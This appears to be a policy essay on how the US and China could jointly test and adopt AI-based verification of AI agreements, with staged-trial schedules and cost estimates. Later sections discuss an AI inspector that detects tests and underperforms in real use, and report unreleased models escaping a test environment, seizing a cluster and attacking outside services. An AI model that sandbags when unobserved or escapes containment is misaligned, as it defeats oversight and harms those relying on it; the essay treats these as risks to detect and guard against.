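Scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on November 24, 2026. The paper draws on past cooperation between countries and examines how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete claims that someone can check. The worked example begins the same way, with a rule about minutes of training.

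Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could carry out research on verification that both would trust. They write that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.

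IFP wants to build the technology in the United States first and involve other countries later if necessary. Shih and colleagues focus more on making sure both countries trust the research itself. IFP's approach would probably produce equipment faster, but the history of CORRTEX suggests that it could lead to a longer argument about whether to accept the equipment.

The paper is also a small piece of evidence of interest within China, where Cankaya had reported finding almost no one working on AI verification for treaties. Dong makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dong writes that AI systems can keep tamper-resistant records of which model ran and what it did, and that others need not take the developer's word for them. Neither publication commits the Chinese government to anything.

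### Which research can rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of such cooperation. Safety research can make AI more capable in general, or help one country catch up with another. It can also expose secrets about sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in equipment the two countries build together.

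Some safety research is riskier than it sounds. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but also makes it more capable. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be among the more suitable areas for cooperation. Several of them work on AI verification and could be expected to favor it, but their reasoning fits the Cold War. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It could explain the early locks without revealing secrets about the weapons. Like those locks, a network splitter is simple compared with an advanced AI model.

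The next table applies the four risks to the worked example.

| Material | Main risk | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mock agreement, test plan and scoring program | Very little | Share everything |
| Designs for network taps and splitters | A partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built equipment | Share the designs, but let each side build its own |
| Weights of the inspecting side's model | The host could copy the model or practice on it | Keep them secret |
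| Disguises that fooled the inspector | They could teach others to cheat | Tell both sides, and publish only after repairs |
| Questions about biological or chemical weapons | They could spread dangerous knowledge | Leave them out |

The disguises are the hardest to deal with. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research could guide evaders and that others could misuse the technology. If the two sides keep a successful disguise secret, outside researchers can't help fix the problem, but if they publish it too early, a third country might use it. Lucid's rule of agreeing before testing begins on how to publish results would at least prevent either side from choosing after it has seen them.

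The states could also each run the same test at home and exchange the results. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this kind of coordination, in which countries pursue a goal separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue it jointly. China would have plenty of qualified staff to run the test. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese regulators already require companies to register and test models, using technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government.

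Parallel tests would reveal less, but each side could doubt the other's data, as the Soviet scientists did in 1959. Such tests would be a reasonable way to practice the procedure but a poor replacement for a joint test.

### Espionage and technology transfer

In Washington, any joint test with China would meet strong suspicion. In April 2026, a House committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where Chan (2026) gave the testimony *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes accusations of AI theft and mutual mistrust even as the two governments discussed warning each other of dangerous incidents. Asia Society expects the rivalry over AI chips and military uses to bring worries about access and security into any talks about safety (*A Pragmatic Roadmap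 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*).

Some conservative critics accept limited cooperation with China. In *The Trump–Xi Summit*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Harding and Smith (2026) accept it if it serves American interests and doesn't harm national security. This is a fair standard for a joint test. The United States would learn whether it could check a Chinese promise about data centers, while Chinese specialists would learn something about how American inspectors work and what they overlook.

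Defenders of cooperation reply that the two countries can limit what they share. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in working with China on safety without trusting it or sharing its most advanced models. An article in Lawfare points to cryptographic methods that would let one country run agreed code on private data and show the other only the result. The other country could be sure that the agreed code had run on the right data, but not that an AI inspector had judged the data correctly.

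The first round of the worked example goes further than these replies, because it uses public models and text and no real secrets. Technology transfer is still a problem. When China is the host, the American inspector would be a computer full of AI chips inside a Chinese building, and the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips. Researchers may also need to check their partners against sanctions lists and their software against export rules, which cover some encryption programs, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The United States could send older chips, because reading 1,000 short files a day doesn't require the newest ones. But it would have to use a public model instead of its secret one, or accept that Chinese engineers might extract the secret model. Either way, China could practice on a copy, so the test would have to include disguises that its engineers had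 prepared that way.

A second round with commercial records would be riskier. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones, so American companies would probably have more to lose. The two governments could stop after the first round if they thought its leakage results were too poor.

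## How much time could staged trials save?

Two rival states could adopt AI-based verification sooner by testing it while they negotiate, instead of finishing each task before starting the next. In an illustrative schedule with invented durations, this cuts the adoption lag from five and a half years to three. To save that time, the states would have to spend money and reveal some information before either had signed anything.

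### Five steps toward reliance

The states could start with tests that expose almost nothing, and depend on the results only at the end.

| Step | What the states do | They move up when | They step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national tests | Each runs the same test plan on its own computers and shares the results | Both meet the agreed limits on missed violations and false alarms | Their results differ by more than chance can explain |
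| Joint tests | Both teams test the system together on mock records | The system also meets the agreed limit on leaks | One disguise fools it repeatedly |
| Reciprocal hosting | Each lets the other install equipment in one working data center | Error rates in both countries stay close to those in the joint tests | A host alters the equipment or blocks an agreed check |
| Trial period | The system runs at the sites a future agreement would cover, and its findings bind no one | The dispute panel has explained every alarm for six months | Alarms pile up without an explanation |
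| Limited reliance | Governments act on the findings for one narrow rule | The system passes a year of hidden checks, and they widen the rule | Someone finds a serious flaw, or a changed inspector fails its test |

Both states have to agree to move to the next stage, but either can decide alone to go back. This protects a government from being rushed and also lets an opponent of the agreement stall. A state that goes back should therefore have to name the condition that failed and the result that would satisfy it. Normally the states would repeat the previous stage, not start again.

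The conditions need numerical thresholds. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* offers three possible ones for a rule that lets a data center answer requests but not train models. The host could prove what it did with more than 95 percent of its computing, it could wipe its machines' memory every few minutes, or recomputation could leave less than 0.01 percent of the capacity for sending out hidden data. The essay's author would want at least one of these and knew of no prototype that reached any.

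The two states could start relying on the monitoring system where a mistake would do the least harm. They could monitor commercial data centers before military ones, since Harack's doubts about today's secure hardware mostly concern state secrets. They could also require only the advance declarations of large training runs that Daley imagines, which would let both states keep developing AI. If the system missed a run, the other state would be surprised, but it wouldn't have held back its own work.

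### From 66 months to 36

The next table gives the same five tasks in both schedules. Only the starting dates differ.

| Task | Length in months | One after another | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the system | 12 | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| National tests | 12 | 12–24 | 12–24 |
| Joint tests | 12 | 24–36 | 12–24 |
| Negotiation | 18 | 36–54 | 12–30 |
| Installation | 12 | 54–66 | 24–36 |

Running the joint tests alongside the national ones saves 12 months. Opening negotiations at month 12, before any results are available, saves another 12. Installing equipment from month 24, while negotiations continue, saves the last 6 months.

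Joint tests can safely begin before the national tests end, because mock records contain no real secrets. The important decision comes at month 24, when the system can go into a working data center only if it has passed both kinds of test. Installation then also serves as reciprocal hosting and the trial period, starting with one site in each country. The last sites would have almost no trial before month 36. Giving every site a six-month trial would extend the schedule to 42 months, still two years shorter than doing everything in turn.

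The saving depends on having enough people. IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technical AI verification, and running two sets of tests at once requires two sets of staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, recommends a stricter order, with pilots first, then attacks by the best available experts, and then manufacturing, because top experts and manufacturers have little time to spare. If a shortage of testers delayed the start of the joint tests to month 18, the tests would end at month 30 and installation at month 42.

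Negotiators also have to be able to negotiate without the test results. They could settle who may enter a data center and leave the permitted false-alarm rate blank. If they waited for the tests, negotiations would run from month 24 to month 42, and the equipment would be ready six months before the agreement.

Finally, someone has to pay for equipment that may never be used. If installation costs $100 million, spread evenly over the year, $50 million will have been spent by the time the talks end at month 30. If the talks have a one-in-five chance of collapsing, the expected loss is $10 million, minus the value of whatever the owners can reuse. A government worried about AI might consider six months well worth that cost.

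Neither schedule includes ratification, which delayed Open Skies for nearly ten years. If legislatures took two years to approve an agreement reached at month 30, it could not take effect before month 54, even if the technical work finished sooner.

### If the tests fail

If a design fails its national tests at month 24, states working in sequence have spent relatively little on it. States on the overlapping schedule have also spent a year on joint tests and a year on negotiations. If repairs and retesting take another year, the overlapping schedule ends at month 48 and the sequential one at month 78. The failure therefore doesn't change the 30-month saving, but it raises the cost of achieving it.

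Some of the loss is permanent, because the rival's engineers will keep what they learned from a year of studying how the system works and where it breaks. A failed joint test also gives opponents in both capitals an argument for ending the talks, whereas a state can keep a failed national test private. A flaw that appears during the trial period is worse, because the equipment may already have exposed commercial secrets. That is a good reason to spend heavily on the tests before month 24, even if they delay the first installation.

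### How soon could the technology be ready?

The schedule allows one year for building, about as fast as any published estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that, if a national government made them a priority, minimal versions of many methods would take months and more robust ones a few years. Harack and colleagues give similar figures for a "crash program" and for longer efforts.

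| Source | What would be ready | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Staff interviews and whistleblower programs | Under 1 year |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI systems that review secret material and report only a harmless result | 1–4 years |
| Harack and colleagues | A politically workable system for a few key data centers | About 1 year |
| Harack and colleagues | More robust systems covering more computing | 1–3 years |
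| Harack and colleagues | Checks on rules for AI-enabled weapons | Still limited after 5 years |

These are rough judgments from a small group of researchers. Aaron Scher is also one of Harack's co-authors, and Miles Brundage worked on both Harack's report and the RAND paper. Harack and colleagues say nobody yet knows for certain whether two rivals could build a secure data center that both trust, or how long it would take. So a year is a fair guess for a first version that covers a few sites, but probably too short for one that could resist a powerful state.

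A longer building phase would not change the number of months saved. If building took three years, the overlapping schedule would last 60 months instead of 90. But governments might find five years too long to be very useful.

According to IFP, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, it would grow about 35-fold over the 36 months of the overlapping schedule and nearly 700-fold over the 66 months needed without overlap. States that started building in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2029 with the overlapping schedule and in mid-2032 without it. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If they are right, even the faster schedule would be too slow to verify limits on that automation.

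The two states could use simpler methods in the meantime. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programs need relatively little preparation, but are unsure how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. AI Frontiers makes a stronger case for the human auditors it proposes, arguing that they could support a slowdown for many years and would leak little that rivals can't already steal. The claim about leaks may be true of some research ideas, but a government that believed it about all of its companies' secrets would not need AI inspectors.

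### Shorter test cycles

The seismic experts in Geneva had two decades to refine their network. Daley argues that AI verification needs "short, revisable cycles" instead, and that these could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. In each cycle, agencies, companies and independent scientists would test what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

The 12 months of testing in the schedule could hold four three-month cycles, each with one month to plan, one to run the test and one to repair what went wrong. A flaw found in the first test would be repaired by month 15 instead of being discovered in a report at month 24. The two governments could discuss each round in their new dialogue on AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported in late September that the next exchange was due by November.

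Short cycles can leave few cases that test the final system. If four rounds each include 60 planted violations and engineers change the system between rounds, the organizers can't simply combine all 240 cases, because only the last 60 test the final version. To get more, the states could freeze the design after the third round and make the fourth one larger.

Speed matters because, as Daley points out, a finding that arrives after a forbidden model has been trained and copied is too late to serve as a warning. In an invented example, a forbidden training run lasts 90 days. Inspectors review records every 30 days, each review has a 50 percent chance of catching the run, and the dispute panel needs two weeks to confirm an alarm. Three reviews have an 88 percent chance of catching the run eventually. But the panel would not confirm an alarm from the third review until day 104, after the run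 had ended, so the chance of a timely warning is only 75 percent. A test that counted only detections would overstate how often the system gives a timely warning.

### A host that behaves well only during the trial

A host that plans to cheat has good reason to follow the rules while its rival is deciding whether to trust the system, so a clean record during the trial is weak evidence of what the host will do later. The states should base their decision on how well the system detects planted violations, which a trial can show.

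Planted violations could also continue after reliance begins. A small group answering to the dispute panel would start short mock training runs at random times, using ordinary customer accounts so that the host's staff couldn't recognize them. The group would give both governments a fingerprint of its schedule in advance. If the system flagged a scheduled run, the panel would announce that it had been a test. The host couldn't falsely claim that an unscheduled run was one of these tests.

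Five hidden cases a month would add up to 60 a year, as many as in the joint test described earlier. They would show whether the system was getting worse, for example because the host had learned to hide training from it, but they would not expose a trick that only the host's intelligence service knew.

Keeping the content of the checks secret would help too. Harack warns that a host that knows the checks in advance can "teach to the test", meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The two sides could agree openly on the equipment and the kinds of question, while the inspecting side kept the specific questions secret. The host would still need some assurance that the secret questions were about the agreement.

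### A model that recognizes a test

An AI inspector might work carefully in a trial, when records look like a test, but miss or ignore violations in ordinary use, either because someone trained it to or as an unintended effect of its training. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing tests could not establish what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. They also warned that a developer might make a model perform badly on purpose, or that the model might do so itself.

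Developers still misjudge how their models will behave in controlled settings. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A host would be unwise to assume that an AI inspector that behaves well in a trial is guaranteed to behave well around real secrets, though the incident does not show that an inspector would cheat.

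The hidden cases offer a partial answer because the states can compare how well the inspector model performs when it can detect that it is being tested and when it probably cannot. If it caught 57 of 60 violations in the announced test but only 45 of 60 hidden ones, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 100, and the states would go back to joint tests. The comparison would fail if the model could also detect the hidden cases, perhaps because mock training runs were shorter than real ones.

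A more reliable safeguard is not to depend on the model alone. Baker and colleagues planned most of their methods around "hard-coded tests", in which programmers specify every step of the analysis in advance. Both sides can read such a program, which they can't do with a model. It would be less flexible than an AI inspector, so it could be used to check simple rules, such as a limit on network traffic, while the AI handled the harder judgments.

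### Replacing the inspector

The states could keep up with new AI models without constant approvals by freezing each version of the inspector for a year and testing its successor in the meantime. Suppose full approval again takes nine months, and a repeat test with equipment the states already trust takes two. With yearly replacements, the inspector in use would be 9 to 21 months old under full approval, but only 2 to 14 months old with the shorter test. A small software repair might need just a few days of testing. A completely new model should go through another joint test with new planted violations, because the host will have seen the old ones.

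The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would make the AI inspector easier to replace, because the network taps could stay in place and the states could write new rules without installing new hardware. A new inspector could also recheck some old records that the previous one had cleared, so a host whose cheating was missed at first could still be caught later.

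Keeping old records to reread later would burden honest hosts, however, because they would have to protect confidential data for longer while models got better at drawing inferences from it. The agreement would need a date after which the host could delete the records.

### Opponents stronger than the testers

University researchers or hired specialists may fail to break a system that an intelligence service could break. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around security features in chips, network taps and sensors until research advances substantially. They recommend having experts attack the technology before it is manufactured. Intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition could do this.

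An agency that finds a weakness may prefer to keep it for its own use. American spies have a reason to tell their own negotiators how China could evade an inspection, but less reason to report a leak that would let them steal Chinese secrets. Each state's agency should therefore look for ways the other side could evade its inspections, and for leaks that could expose its own secrets when it hosts. The states would still disagree about how much of each agency's findings to share.

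Combining several kinds of check would help only if a single attack can't defeat most of them. If three independent methods each missed 20 percent of violations, all three would miss the same violation less than 1 percent of the time. But if two of them shared software, an attack on it would leave only the third method, which would still miss 20 percent. The methods should depend on different equipment and people, and at least one should involve no computers at the host's site. Baker and colleagues also suggest publishing some technical details for outsiders to check and keeping others secret, which would make it harder for an attacker to practice on an exact copy.

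### Early reliance or false assurance?

Governments that wait for a nearly perfect system will have no agreement in the meantime. Governments that rely on a poor one may hold back their own AI work while a rival cheats. If *q* is the chance that the system is seriously flawed, *B* the benefit of relying on it early when it works, and *L* the loss from trusting it when it doesn't, early reliance is worthwhile when

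*q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If an agreement is worth one unit a month to each state, having it 30 months sooner is worth 30 units. If a state would lose 120 units by trusting a flawed system under a strict limit on AI development, the state should accept at most a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw. With a narrower rule, perhaps one requiring only warnings, the benefit might fall to 15 units and the loss to 30. The state could then accept a 33 percent chance. Limited reliance makes sense in this example because it reduces the possible loss by three quarters and the benefit by half.

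Nobody knows the real values, and they would differ between the two states. The loss would also be larger if a government cut back its own intelligence gathering because it trusted the new system, so governments should keep watching through satellites and other sources. Daley suggests graduated consequences for violations, such as stricter inspections or loss of market access, which are easier to reverse if an alarm proves false.

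The people who choose the schedule would not bear all of its costs.

| What goes wrong | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| The states wait too long | The public in both countries, and countries with no part in the talks |
| The system misses a violation | The state that kept the agreement, and its AI companies |
| The system raises a false alarm | The honest host, which must reveal more to clear itself |
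| The equipment leaks secrets | The company or agency whose data center hosted it |
| The talks fail after installation begins | Whoever paid for the equipment |

AI companies appear twice in the table, and governments would probably need their cooperation for reciprocal hosting. A government could pay for the equipment and choose sites that hold no unreleased models. It could also promise compensation for leaks, but a company might never find out that a rival had copied its methods, and would struggle to prove that the inspection caused the leak.
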